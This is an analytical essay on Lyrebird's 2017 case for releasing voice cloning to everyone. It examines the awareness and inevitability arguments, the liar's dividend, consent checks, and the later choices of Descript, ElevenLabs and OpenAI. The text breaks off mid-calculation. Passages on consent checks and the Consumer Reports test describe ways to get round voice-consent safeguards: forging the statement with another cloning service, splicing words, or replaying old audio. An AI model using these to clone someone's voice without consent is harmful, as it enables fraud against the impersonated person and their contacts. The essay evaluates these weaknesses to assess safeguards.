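# Lyrebird's 2017 ethics statement on voice cloning and its case for public release

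## What Lyrebird published in April 2017

Lyrebird was an artificial intelligence company in Montreal that worked on voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to make software speak any text in that person's voice. On 24 April 2017 it put its first samples online, in the voices of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and announced a product that would copy anyone's voice from one minute of audio. Its website also had a short page headed "Ethics", where the founders conceded that their technology could be used for fraud and identity theft and that it weakened recordings as evidence. They proposed to address these problems by letting everyone use the technology.

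People now associate two arguments for public release with Lyrebird's ethics page. The awareness argument is that release reduces the harm by teaching the public that recordings can be fake. The inevitability argument is that withholding the technology achieves little because others will build it anyway. Only the awareness argument appears in the parts of the launch text that the press quoted.

### The company and its demonstration

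Alexandre de Brébisson, Kundan Kumar and Jose Sotelo founded Lyrebird while they were PhD students at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), a University of Montreal laboratory. The company is named after an Australian bird that imitates other species and sometimes chainsaws. Y Combinator's *Lyrebird*, a profile on the start-up investor's website, lists de Brébisson as chief executive and traces the product to several months of research at the lab. Yoshua Bengio, who directed MILA, and Aaron Courville advised the company. Descript, which makes audio-editing software, later bought it.

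Lyrebird launched on 24 April 2017. Product Hunt's *Lyrebird* (2017), a listing on a site for new products, gives that date, and The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice from just 1 minute* (2017) appeared the same day.

The company launched a set of recordings that visitors could listen to, but they could not yet clone a voice themselves. In one series, the imitation Trump repeated "I am not a robot. My intonation is always different", with a new intonation each time. In a longer clip, all three voices discussed the start-up. The planned product was an API, an online interface that lets other people's programs use a company's software, usually for a fee. The Loop's *New AI copies anyone's voice* (2017) reprinted the announcement, in which Lyrebird said the system would compute a "unique key" for a speaker from a minute of sound, even noisy sound, and then use the key to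 generate any speech. Lyrebird suggested uses such as audiobooks in famous voices, speech for people with disabilities, animated films and video games.

### How one minute can be enough

At the time, Siri and Alexa spoke by joining pieces of recordings that one speaker had made for the purpose. Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* explained that giving such an assistant a new voice meant recording every word it might need. A minute of speech contains roughly 150 words, too few to clone a voice this way.

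Lyrebird used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Engineers train such a network on hours of speech with transcripts, and it learns which sounds go with which letters and words, and how the voice rises and falls over a sentence. If the recordings come from several people, it also learns how speakers differ. Such systems usually store those differences as a short list of numbers for each speaker, and Lyrebird's "unique key" was presumably one of these lists.

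Learning a new voice is then much easier, because the network already has what all speakers share and the minute of audio only has to determine the numbers that set this speaker apart. De Brébisson told Scientific American that different voices have a lot in common, which makes each further voice faster to learn, though more audio would still help. Once the key exists, a user types a sentence and the network generates it in that voice, whether or not the speaker ever said any of the words.

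The Chinese internet company Baidu built a similar system soon afterwards, and its figures give an idea of how much audio each stage needs. *Baidu voice clone*, a 2018 article, reports that the first stage used more than 800 hours of audio from 2,400 speakers. To copy a new voice, Baidu's best version needed 100 snippets of no more than five seconds each, or a little over eight minutes at most. A version using ten snippets, under a minute of audio, still deceived a voice recognition system more than 95 per cent of the time.

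Lyrebird's own training data are less clear. According to NVIDIA's *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio*, the company trained its network on a man and a woman, each reading ten hours of audiobooks. Two speakers seem very few for learning how voices vary, and de Brébisson spoke of "several". For details, NVIDIA pointed to *SampleRNN*, a research paper on "unconditional" generation, in which a model produces sound without a text to read. NVIDIA may therefore have described the training data for the research model, not for the model that produced the Trump clips.

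Computing the key took a good deal of processing power, but generating speech from it took little. The company claimed it could produce a thousand sentences in less than half a second. This matters for misuse about as much as the one minute of audio does, because once someone has made one fake of a voice, making a second takes almost no extra effort.

The samples were uneven in quality. In The Verge's *Lyrebird claims it can recreate any voice using just one minute*, the reporter thought the Trump imitation was good but the other voices were noticeably more robotic. A writer for the security company Sophos said Trump sounded as if he had "a mouth full of muffin". On a programme that Alabama Public Radio (2017) carried on 5 May, one host found the clips creepy and the other said they would not fool anybody yet. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific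 American that he heard a buzzing noise and a faint robotic sheen, and that the voices never breathed or smacked their lips as real speakers do. He thought convincing imitation in real time was a few years away.

All these listeners knew the voices were fake before they heard them, and the company had picked the clips. Their verdicts are therefore little evidence of whether an unsuspecting person on a bad phone line would have noticed the fake. Baumann expected that it would remain possible to detect tampering, but would not say "that everybody will check".

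### The ethics page

Crowe (2017) quoted the page most fully, reproducing three paragraphs in *Lyrebird AI Learns to Copy Voices in 1 Minute*. Sophos printed the second and third in the same words, and The Next Web printed the third on launch day, so there is little doubt about the wording.

The ethics statement opens with a sales claim that Lyrebird was the first company to reproduce a voice so accurately from so little audio. Adobe's prototype VoCo needed twenty minutes. The founders then wrote that such a technology raised "important societal issues".

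Lyrebird next claimed that societies, and the courts of many countries in particular, treat voice recordings as strong evidence. It cited no law or case, but the claim was hardly controversial in 2017. Recordings persuade people largely because they are hard to fake. Until then, faking one took a gifted impressionist or someone willing to splice together many taped recordings.

The founders then said that their technology put this evidence in question because it made recordings easy to manipulate. "Manipulate" is imprecise, since the software produced new speech rather than altering old recordings, but their point still holds. People may believe a false recording, or they may stop believing a true one. The founders listed only dangers that come from believing false recordings: misled diplomats, fraud, and any other problem caused by stealing someone's identity.

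That list is short but broad. "Fraud" covers the cases The Next Web raised the same day, in which a caller sounds like a relative or a boss. But the list leaves out the people whose voices the software copies. A person might object to a stranger making her voice say things even if no listener is deceived. The quoted paragraphs don't mention asking permission, although the demonstration used the voices of three people who had good reason to object.

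### "No such risks"

After describing the dangers, the founders wrote that by releasing the technology to anyone, "we want to ensure that there will be no such risks". They hoped everyone would soon know that voices could be copied, and they wanted to draw attention to how little audio recordings might prove in the near future.

Taken literally, the sentence cannot be right. A rough sum shows why. Let *n* be the number of attempts to deceive someone with a cloned voice, *p* the chance that the target believes it, and *L* the average loss when the deception works. The expected harm is

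*n* × *p* × *L*

Release lowers *p* if people hear about the technology and grow warier, but it also raises *n* because more people have the tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that without release fraudsters would make 100 attempts on an unsuspecting public and succeed in half of them. If release brings 1,000 attempts, the success rate would have to fall below one in twenty for there to be fewer victims than before. The risk would vanish only if *p* reached zero, and de Brébisson did not believe that it would. He conceded to The Verge that people still fall for convincing doctored photographs even though everybody has heard of Photoshop.

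"We want to ensure" can express a hope. The sentence also comes closer to the truth if read more narrowly. The worst situation is arguably one in which a single group has the technology and everybody else still trusts what they hear. Releasing the technology for anyone to use would end that group's secret advantage. The founders may have meant this, though they did not write it.

No interpretation of the statement preserves the value of recordings as evidence. Lyrebird's remedy protects people from believing fakes by having them believe recordings less, so if the public learns the lesson, genuine recordings lose weight along with forged ones. The founders come close to admitting this in their closing remark about how little recordings might prove.

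The founders also did not explain why public awareness required public access. The press and radio listeners had already learned about voice cloning from the samples, at a time when nobody outside the company could clone a voice.

### What the founders added later

Whether release increases the number of attempts depends on what would happen without it. If a rival is about to offer the same tool, attempts will rise whatever Lyrebird does, and Lyrebird can influence only how well prepared people are. This is the inevitability argument, and it does not appear in the three paragraphs from the launch page.

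The argument that the technology was inevitable came from interviews. On 25 April, The Verge updated its article with remarks by de Brébisson, who said "This technology is going to happen" and that if Lyrebird did not do it, someone else would. ETF Trends later quoted Sotelo as saying that stopping technology is not possible. Speaking to the broadcaster KQED, however, Sotelo gave the awareness argument, comparing voice cloning to faked photographs.

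The company later rewrote its public statement. WhatsYourTech.ca's *Canadian Developer Says Voice-imitation Technology Raises ‘Societal Issues’* (2017) was still quoting the launch wording on 1 September 2017. By 22 January 2018, The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice and it scared me* (2018) was quoting a different version, in which Lyrebird is still making the technology available to anyone, but "introducing it incrementally so that society can adapt to it". The reporter credited these words to the company without naming the ethics page. If they did come from that page, it changed in the same few months that the company released its first public trial version, which Product Hunt dates to 7 September 2017, and the two may well have happened together.

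Lyrebird's ethics page included the inevitability argument by September 2019 at the latest. The Sociable's *Deepfake creators and destroyers are chasing the same tail* (2019) quoted the page, which asked readers to imagine that Lyrebird had decided against release. Others would then develop the technology, and "who knows if their intentions would be as sincere as ours". Two students, Đỗ and Nguyễn, seem to paraphrase the same passage in a set of undated slides, *Ethics in the voice recreating technology of Lyrebird*. In their version, the others then sell the technology to an ill-intentioned organisation. The slides also mention introducing it "to the world in the best possible manner", which sounds like the gradual approach of January 2018, so both ideas may have appeared on the same page.

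The versions differ in argument as well as tone. In April 2017 the founders presented release as a solution to the dangers. The later text presents it as the better of two options, because the technology will arrive regardless. This claim is easier to defend, and it depends on whether Lyrebird's competitors would develop the technology themselves.

### What the company promised

Lyrebird's main promise, that the technology would be available to anyone, was on its ethics page from the first day. The company also had its imitation Obama call this good news. In May, Sophos reported that the first samples would be free, and that developers and companies would then pay according to the number they ordered. More than 6,000 people signed up for early access within a day or so of the launch. Lyrebird gave them no release date, and the trial version came out four and a half months later.

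In its launch material, Lyrebird promised that anyone could be a customer and that the API would copy anyone's voice. The company could have kept the API open to all customers while limiting which voices it would copy, because an API runs on its owner's computers and the owner decides what it will accept. One such limit is a consent check, which requires a person to take part before the software will clone their voice.

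By January 2018, Lyrebird required The Next Web's reporter to record thirty sentences that appeared on his screen before it would copy a voice, so he could not simply upload a speech by Kim Jong-un. The company also offered to check whether suspect audio that people sent in was authentic. Customers could still get a high-quality copy of someone else's voice if they had that person's permission, but it was unclear to the reporter how Lyrebird would verify this.

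## The arguments for and against releasing it to everyone

The founders gave their reasons for release in pieces, partly on the ethics page and partly in interviews. Alexandre de Brébisson put most of them into one answer to the news site TechCrunch, which Lomas (2017) printed in *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era*. With what Jose Sotelo told KQED, it makes an argument with five premises:

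1. If Lyrebird withholds voice cloning, somebody else will build it.
2. That builder may have worse motives, and may hide the technology from part of the population.
3. Public release makes people aware that software can copy a voice.
4. People who know this are harder to deceive.
5. The benefits, such as speech for people who have lost their voice, audiobooks and personal assistants, outweigh the harms.

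Therefore Lyrebird should let everyone use it.

This is a better case than the promise of "no such risks", because it compares release with what would happen otherwise. But even if all five premises are true, they show only that releasing the technology to everyone is better than doing nothing. Releasing it to fewer people, or a year later, might be better still. Sotelo only asserted otherwise. He admitted to KQED that a world in which nobody can trust audio was not a comforting one, "but we believe this is basically the only solution available".

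### Whether inevitability settles the matter

Outside observers found it easy to believe that someone else would build the technology. Lomas called the argument "a fair point". Steve Weber, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information, told KQED that another developer would soon build it if Lyrebird did not, and he was confident that governments were already working on it.

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron later argued in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that a dangerous technology stays contained only if it needs a scarce input that someone can guard, as nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium. Faking voices and video takes knowledge and data, and the academics and companies that have the knowledge often want to publish or sell it. Chesney and Citron conclude that the technology will spread rapidly whatever anyone does to safeguard it.

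But even if somebody is bound to build a tool, it matters when it arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that easy voice cloning costs the public $10 million in its first year, $6 million in its second, $3 million in its third and $1 million a year after that, as people learn to be careful. If Lyrebird releases it now, the public loses $20 million over four years. If a rival releases the same tool two years later, the public loses only $16 million by the same date. Waiting also delays the benefits by two years. But as long as people learn equally fast whoever releases the tool, going first does not reduce the losses.

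The inevitability argument therefore needs a reason to think that people would learn more, or with less harm, from Lyrebird's release than from a rival's. De Brébisson gave one when he told Lomas that other builders "might have bad intentions, maybe hiding it from a part of the population". People cannot learn to be careful about a tool they have never heard of. He also said that Lyrebird was not selling the technology to one particular company or government. This concern about secrecy is probably the strongest part of the founders' case, and Chesney and Citron thought states were very likely doing classified research of this kind. But it is mainly a reason to tell people about voice cloning rather than to release it, because a government that already has the tool in secret would keep it whatever Lyrebird did.

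The founders could also have argued that early fakes teach people about voice cloning while doing little harm. Lomas heard "a distinctly metallic rasp" in the samples of April 2017. People who first encounter voice cloning while it still sounds like that have some time to adjust before the copies are perfect. Lyrebird came close to this argument when it later talked about introducing the technology incrementally.

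### How a capability becomes a crime

How easy the tool is to use also matters. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, examine this using voice cloning as their running example. They identify three stages that have to happen between a research result and regular criminal use, but do not take a side on whether researchers should publish.

First, criminals have to realise that the capability would help them, and may have to convince a superior that it is worth the cost. Next, they have to use it, which is much easier if they can run a program than if they have to hire an engineer, and easier still if it fits into something they already do. Phone scams already existed in 2019, and callers in the United States could easily fake the number on the victim's screen, so criminals could add a cloned voice to scams they already ran. Finally, the crime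 has to pay well enough for them to continue.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also distinguish three ways in which research can help people along this path:

- A **product hazard** is software that people can use directly for harm, even if they have little skill or are only doing it for fun.
- A **data hazard** is detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that helps people who have some technical ability but no research team.
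- An **attention hazard** is publicity that gives wrongdoers the idea.

Lyrebird's API would have been a product hazard but much less of a data hazard, because API customers use a model without receiving a copy. The launch was already an attention hazard months before there was a product.

A capability can stay at an early stage for years. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time. Its makers did not share their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into a product that was easy to use. Synthetic faces, by contrast, became widely available. For well over a year only people with technical skills could make good ones, but then websites began to produce them for anyone, which helped people who open fake accounts. Face2Face is only one case, and there may have been more demand for voice cloning. But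 it shows that even if someone is going to build a tool, it won't necessarily be available to everyone soon.

Misuse of a tool becomes much harder to address once the tool is easy to use and criminals have found it profitable. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet, since wider access generally cannot be undone. Microsoft withdrew the speech-generation code for *VibeVoice* (2025) over misuse less than two weeks after publishing it, but users kept a community copy online. Lyrebird could at least have shut down its API, but fraudsters would still have known that voice cloning works.

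A company that waits to release a technology gives an advantage to competitors who do not. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, but they still think that slowing a technology's spread can reduce harm if others use the time to build defences.

### Whether awareness requires access

The founders then argued that public release makes people aware of voice cloning. De Brébisson's own figures cast doubt on whether release was necessary for this. He told Lomas that in one day, before the API existed, the website had 100,000 visits and visitors played a million samples. Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release* reports that OpenAI later deliberately took the same approach when it demonstrated its Voice Engine without a wide release and said that it hoped to "start a dialogue".

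The million plays averaged ten per visit, so they came from at most about 100,000 people, most of whom presumably already followed technology news. Press coverage reached many more, but a demonstration may still miss the people a telephone fraudster would call.

The comparison with Photoshop supports the founders' case for release. "It is similar to what Photoshop did", de Brébisson said of releasing the API. People became familiar with doctored photographs by seeing them everywhere, including some made by friends, rather than through an announcement from Adobe. If a voice-cloning tool were in general use, people who never read about Lyrebird might learn in the same way that voices can be faked. That is an advantage over a demonstration, but people would learn partly through pranks and frauds.

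Publicity also has drawbacks, because fraudsters can get ideas from the news. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that the remedies for different hazards can conflict. Saying little to journalists about criminal uses avoids giving criminals the idea, but some public alarm may be necessary before telephone companies make it harder to fake a caller's number or online platforms pay for software that detects cloned voices.

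### What an informed listener can do

Sotelo also compared voice cloning to Photoshop. He told KQED that if you saw a picture of him standing on the moon, you would probably think it was fake because you know that image-editing software exists. But you would also doubt it because hardly anyone has been to the moon. A fraudster will choose a more likely story, such as a daughter whose car has broken down or a manager who wants an invoice paid today. Knowing about voice cloning then helps only if it makes the listener stop and check. Doctored photographs still fool people, as de Brébisson had conceded.

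The Verge wrote that Lyrebird's fix "feels far from adequate". Deirdre Mulligan, of Berkeley's Center for Law and Technology, told KQED that people treat transparency as "some magic pixie dust". She said companies disclose what they are doing and assume that the public will become knowledgeable and protect itself. "What kind of self-help are you going to do?" she asked. In the launch text, as the press quoted it, the founders wanted people to rely less on recordings but did not suggest what to rely on instead.

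Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, was also pessimistic about prevention. He told Scientific American that there was currently no way to stop people from using the technology to make fraudulent audio, and that the risk of meeting a fake was "the new reality". If he is right, preparing people for forgeries looks more urgent, but there are also fewer safeguards against the extra forgeries that release would add.

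In *Forging Voice*, a post on his blog, Schneier (2017) wrote that the larger risk was real-time forgery, in which an attacker on the telephone sounds like someone the victim knows. "I don't think we're ready for this", he added, since people use voices to identify each other all the time. The Photoshop comparison works badly for such calls, because a newspaper or a court can have a suspicious recording examined, as it can a photograph, but someone who answers the phone has only a few seconds to judge the voice.

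Perhaps the best reply to Mulligan came from a reader named Clive Robinson, in a comment under Schneier's post. When fax machines were new, he wrote, people treated a fax like a posted document, but they became more careful after one or two frauds against banks. He expected the same with voices. Listeners also notice whether a request makes sense, and they can check it through another channel. A person can hang up and call back on a number they already have, and a bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. But people do not acquire these habits and procedures just by learning that voice cloning exists. Robinson also expected "an initial problematic period", and in his fax example people learned from the frauds.

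### The liar's dividend

Awareness can also do harm, because it helps guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Chesney and Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. If everyone knows that software can copy voices, a politician secretly recorded taking a bribe can call the recording a fake, and some people will believe it. That denial would be hopeless if the public thought voices were impossible to copy. Chesney and Citron write that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public".

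This weakens the awareness argument, because the liar exploits the same belief that protects people from forgeries. Warning the public can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose that five of 100 recordings are fake. A trusting public believes them all and is wrong five times. A warned public that rejects 40 per cent of the recordings, but cannot tell which are fake, rejects two fakes and 38 genuine recordings. It is wrong about those 38 and about the three fakes it still believes, which makes 41 errors.

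More generally, if *f* is the share of recordings that are fake and *r* is the share that people reject at random, the warning changes the error rate by

*r* × (1 − 2*f*)

This is positive, meaning more errors, as long as fewer than half of all recordings are fake. The formula counts every error as equally bad, although losing one's savings to a fake is worse than doubting an unimportant genuine clip. But indiscriminate doubt is clearly a poor defence when fakes are rare, as they were in 2017. To be useful, awareness has to help people tell fakes from genuine recordings, or at least make them check.

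The problem had already appeared with video by 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention that people used allegations that videos were faked to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

A defender of Lyrebird could answer that the liar's dividend comes from the technology's existence, so liars would benefit whoever released the tool. Keeping the public ignorant would preserve the value of recordings only by leaving people exposed to forgers, and if recordings really have become easy to forge, people ought to trust them less. This is reasonable over the long run, but public release makes the liar's excuse more plausible than a demonstration does. If only a few laboratories can clone a voice, a politician who claims that a real recording is fake has to suggest that one of them helped to frame him, but after public release he can blame anyone.

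### Hammers and benefits

The remaining premise is that the benefits outweigh the harms. De Brébisson told Lomas that they did, adding that "a hammer can be used to build but also to break". Sotelo mentioned cancer patients who can no longer speak and people who would like to hear a dead relative again. KQED's reporter found the second use interesting but a bit unsettling.

The hammer comparison shows that a tool can have both good and bad uses, but not whether the good outweighs the bad. Dynamite has both too, and shops do not sell it to everyone. The benefits and harms of voice cloning also fall on different people. A customer who wants a cheap audiobook gains from the technology, while a person who loses money to a fake call may never have used it.

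Many of the benefits do not require unrestricted access. A patient usually wants a copy of her own voice, and a famous narrator can sign a contract, so both uses are compatible with a consent check. The founders could have objected that a check might exclude some patients. Someone who has already lost her voice cannot read set sentences aloud to show consent, and may have only old recordings to offer.

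Developers still use this argument. *MimicLM* (2026), a paper on a system that imitates a voice from three seconds of audio, repeats the hammer argument by calling the technology "neutral", with an impact that depends on how people deploy and regulate it. It also recommends consent mechanisms, watermarks, detectors and laws against unauthorised cloning. *BanglaBox* (2026), which presents a speech system for the Bangla language, says that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks of misuse "when the system is used responsibly". The software puts a detectable mark on its output, but the paper's claim leaves out irresponsible use, which is what critics object to.

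Peng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceCraft*, give a fuller defence of release. Their system edits recordings and copies voices from a few seconds of audio. When listeners compared its edited speech with the original recordings, they found the edited version more natural 40.3 per cent of the time and the original 43.6 per cent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the risks of fraud and misinformation but write that there are "compelling reasons to advocate for its release", mainly that researchers can study the system and develop countermeasures faster. Peng and colleagues were themselves working on detection and watermarking.

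This is close to Lyrebird's argument, with researchers in place of the public. It addresses Mulligan's point, because researchers know how to use such a system's output to train and test detectors. But it does not explain why everybody else should have the system too. Peng and colleagues released an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it outside the developers' control. If the detectors turn out to be inadequate, nobody can take the copies back.

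### Release as a range of options

Ovadya and Whittlestone think that treating release as a yes-or-no choice makes this debate more polarised than it has to be. Developers can choose what to release: a working system, the code, the trained model, or only a paper. Inworld, for instance, published training code but withheld the model's weights, according to its *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025). Developers can also choose who gets access, from everyone to applicants they approve one by one. They can release immediately, after a fixed delay, or in stages of increasing power.

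Sotelo's "only solution" was one of several. Another was to wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technology, which would have suited a company that believed a rival's release was inevitable. Lyrebird could have demonstrated its voices, kept the API ready and opened it when a competitor opened its own. A start-up looking for investors had obvious reasons not to wait, but they were commercial. A further option was the consent check Lyrebird later introduced, which Ovadya and Whittlestone cite, though they add that no such safeguard is perfect.

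Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much openness matters in research. But the case for releasing voice cloning to everyone depends mostly on two factual questions. The first is whether anyone could have held the technology back long enough to make a difference. The second is whether knowing about fake voices makes people better at recognising them or only more suspicious of real ones.

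## Whether voice cloning could have been held back

Lyrebird's founders argued that nobody could stop voice cloning, but the company held back most of what it had announced. Product Hunt lists its April 2017 launch as "An API to copy anyone's voice". The trial version that September, listed as "Create your own digital voice using AI", copied only the user's own voice.

The trial version was also less impressive than the launch had suggested. One user commented under *Lyrebird Beta*, Hodgins's post about the trial on the same site, that the copy "barely sounds like me apart from one or two words". Another found it pretty accurate, but only after 100 sentences.

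Lyrebird later opened an API to everyone, but it was narrower than the one it had promised. The company told developers they could use this Vocal Avatar API to build their users' voices into their applications. It does not seem ever to have offered the public an API that could copy anyone's voice from a recording. The closest it came was in January 2018, when it offered to copy another person's voice for customers who had permission. Even so, the tagline of its Product Hunt launch that month was "Copy the voice of anyone".

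Lyrebird may have made the change for technical reasons as well as out of caution. When users read sentences chosen by the software, the words in the recording are already known, and the sentences can cover many different sounds. A voice is easier to learn from such a recording than from a noisy clip of a speech. But Descript, which bought Lyrebird in September 2019, kept the restriction and now describes it as "a deliberate limit rather than a technical one".

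Descript's software already let podcasters delete audio by deleting words from a transcript. With Lyrebird's technology, they could also add audio by typing. Descript called this feature Overdub, offered it first in a closed trial, and restricted it to the user's own voice. Lyrebird's public demonstration disappeared, and its website began redirecting visitors to Descript, according to *Descript Acquires Lyrebird and Lands $15 Million in Funding*. So for a while, fewer people could use Lyrebird's technology than in 2018.

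### What a consent check blocks

Descript credited the Lyrebird team with the method that enforced this limit: anyone who wanted to clone a voice had to record randomly generated sentences. In Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), a company that hosts AI models published code for a similar check, which works like this:

1. The software generates a new sentence, in which the speaker agrees to the cloning, and shows it on the screen.
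2. The speaker reads it aloud into a microphone.
3. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and the software compares the text with the sentence on the screen.
4. If they match, the software learns the voice from that same recording.

A fraudster who has an hour of someone's speeches fails at the third step because the speeches do not contain the sentence. He could splice it from separate words, but he would have to find all of them and start again whenever the sentence changed. He also cannot read the sentence himself and then upload the speeches, because the software would learn his own voice. A company that accepts a separate sample has to check that the same person speaks in both recordings.

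The check cannot reliably tell a live speaker from a good synthetic one, and Hugging Face concedes that somebody could produce the sentence with another cloning system. The harm is limited because a fraudster who can do that already has a copy of the victim's voice and gains at most a better one. But the usefulness of one company's check still depends on what other companies sell.

A fraudster could also persuade the victim to read the sentence, perhaps by offering paid voice work, although this is harder if the sentence mentions voice cloning. The check also happens only once, so it doesn't limit what people later do with the clone.

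Companies can also enforce their own rules badly. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg Opinion column *OpenAI Can Clone Voices. That Doesn't Mean It Should* describes how Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian YouTuber, found hundreds of videos using her body and voice on a Chinese app. One carried the watermark of HeyGen, a company whose website said it required consent, and Loiek said it was "obvious this part wasn't working."

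### Descript's ethics statement

Descript also replaced the reasoning on Lyrebird's 2017 ethics page, shifting the focus from society's trust in recordings to the person whose voice is used: "We believe you should own and control the use of your digital voice."

The resulting rule has loosened. In the September 2019 version, individuals could create a model only "of their own voice". Poynter (2019) quoted part of that version, and robenkleene copied out more of it in *Descript Podcast Studio*. Descript now says that customers can create only voices "authorized by the voice's owner". A producer can therefore clone the voice of a presenter who agrees to it, which is close to what Lyrebird offered in January 2018.

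The company partly kept its 2017 promise of access by letting anyone copy their own voice. It dropped the promise to copy anyone's voice, along with the hope that there would be "no such risks". Descript's answer on how to detect deepfakes begins "It's unclear", and the company warns that fakes may improve faster than the technology for detecting them. It keeps a small part of the awareness argument in its advice to be "critical consumers of everything we see, hear, and read".

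Descript acknowledges that many companies offer similar technology, the fact Lyrebird's founders had used in their inevitability argument for release. But Descript concludes that those companies should adopt restrictions like its own.

### Adobe, ElevenLabs and OpenAI

Other companies faced the same decision. Adobe previewed VoCo, a voice-cloning program, in November 2016, five months before Lyrebird's launch, and never released it. This is a doubtful example of restraint, because VoCo was a research prototype that Adobe had not meant to sell. Either way, others went on to offer voice cloning, including Resemble AI and 15.ai, which imitated fictional characters.

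ElevenLabs, founded in 2022, opened a trial version of its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, and users of the message board 4chan soon made celebrities' voices read hateful messages. The company then restricted cloning to paying customers. This probably put off some pranksters, who would have to pay and could be identified by the payment, but it did not stop people with a stronger motive. A year later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged them from voting in the presidential primary, and audio experts concluded that the caller had used ElevenLabs.

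ElevenLabs benefited commercially from releasing early. It had more than a million registered users by June 2023, and a sale of staff shares in September 2026 valued it at $22 billion.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that held the technology back. In late 2022, shortly before ElevenLabs opened to the public, it developed Voice Engine, a model that can copy a voice from a 15-second sample. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company first used the model only for a few preset voices made from recordings of professional actors.

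In March 2024, OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it would preview the cloning ability but "not widely release" it. A small group of partners could use it if they obtained the speaker's explicit consent and told listeners the voice was artificial. OpenAI thought any broad release should include a consent check and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy.

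Olson expected this caution to be short-lived. OpenAI had withheld its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, then released it in full nine months later. She told readers not to be surprised if Voice Engine came out later in 2024. It did not, and BGR noted that it was still unreleased more than a year after its announcement. In December 2025 OpenAI widened access to what it now calls Custom Voices, but only for "eligible customers", Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice*.

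As of late 2026, OpenAI still limits voice cloning to approved customers, who must first contact its sales team. Once approved, they submit a sample of up to a minute and a second recording of the same speaker reading a set consent sentence. This check is weaker than one that uses a random sentence, because someone who forges the set sentence once can reuse the forgery. Since October 2026, any API customer has been able to create a voice from a written description, but this involves no recording, and OpenAI tells users not to request an imitation of a named person.

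Snell (2026), in *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, reports that OpenAI will shut off its older text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027. These seem to include the models that Voice Engine powered, so Voice Engine itself is apparently near its end.

OpenAI has kept unrestricted voice cloning from the public for about four years, which shows that a company can withhold a technology even when its rivals do not. But the public could still get voice cloning elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that a number of start-ups already sold it when OpenAI announced Voice Engine, and Google now offers it to developers too (*Voice replication*). OpenAI's restraint may still have made some difference, since Olson thought the company could launch better products than its rivals, and it could have added voice cloning to ChatGPT.

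### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested how easily someone could clone a voice without permission. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio with each product.

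ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify had no technical way to confirm consent. According to IT Brew (2025), researchers only had to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or make a similar declaration. Resemble AI asked for a recording made in real time, so the researchers played old audio from a computer, NBC Miami reported.

Of the six companies, Descript had the strongest safeguard. It required a recorded consent statement, which NBC Miami described as difficult to fake except with another cloning service. Four of the other five companies required little more than ticking a box, so a fraudster could use one of them to clone the voice, make the clone read Descript's statement, and upload the recording.

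The Consumer Reports test used one employee's voice, and it showed what someone could do with these products rather than how often people misuse them. According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs says its existing safeguards include a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures and a "voice CAPTCHA", which makes users read a text aloud. An ordinary employee's voice would not trigger the block, and the CAPTCHA evidently did not apply to the product that Consumer Reports used.

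The result still counts against a strict version of the inevitability argument. By January 2018 Lyrebird, a small start-up, required users to read sentences from a screen. Seven years later, four widely used services required less of their users. They could have built a similar check but chose not to, and a law could change that. Consumer Reports thinks companies with minimal safeguards may already be breaking consumer protection law.

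### What anyone can download

Laws and company policies can do much less to restrict open-weight models, which people run on their own computers. Hugging Face wrote in October 2025 that a few seconds of recorded speech were enough to make anyone's voice say almost anything, and that the copy sometimes sounded almost exactly like the real person. Its demonstration uses a model called Chatterbox and prompts the speaker to say a consent sentence of about 20 words, which takes around eight seconds. MimicLM, from 2026, needs only three seconds of recorded speech, compared with the minute Lyrebird needed in 2017.

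Hugging Face's consent check is voluntary, because anyone who runs the code can remove it. The company explains how to modify the code so that the model learns from uploaded recordings of speakers who have agreed to this. One reader soon published a version with a different cloning model.

Running such a model still takes some technical skill, or help from someone who has it. An online service that accepts any clip from anyone is easier to misuse, so restrictions on such services can still hinder people who would not bother to install anything.

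### Did restraint make a difference?

The founders were right that somebody else would build voice cloning if they did not. Lyrebird never gave the public a tool for copying any voice, and by 2023 other companies had. De Brébisson had warned of secretive builders, but ElevenLabs and its competitors advertised the technology to attract customers, and that is how the public learned about it. Some government may also have used it secretly.

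The dates suggest that the caution of earlier companies may have delayed casual misuse by several years but done little about organised fraud. Ovadya and Whittlestone cite a BBC report from July 2019 about thieves who used fake voices to steal money. Lyrebird had launched only two years earlier, and its own tool had a consent check. The wave of celebrity fakes on 4chan came in January 2023, when ElevenLabs let people use its tool without such a check. But cloned voices also improved a great deal in that time, and pranksters may have had little interest in the poor copies of 2017.

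A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Let *B* be the number of harmful attempts that a restriction blocks, and *s* the share of those that succeed with another tool instead. The restriction then prevents

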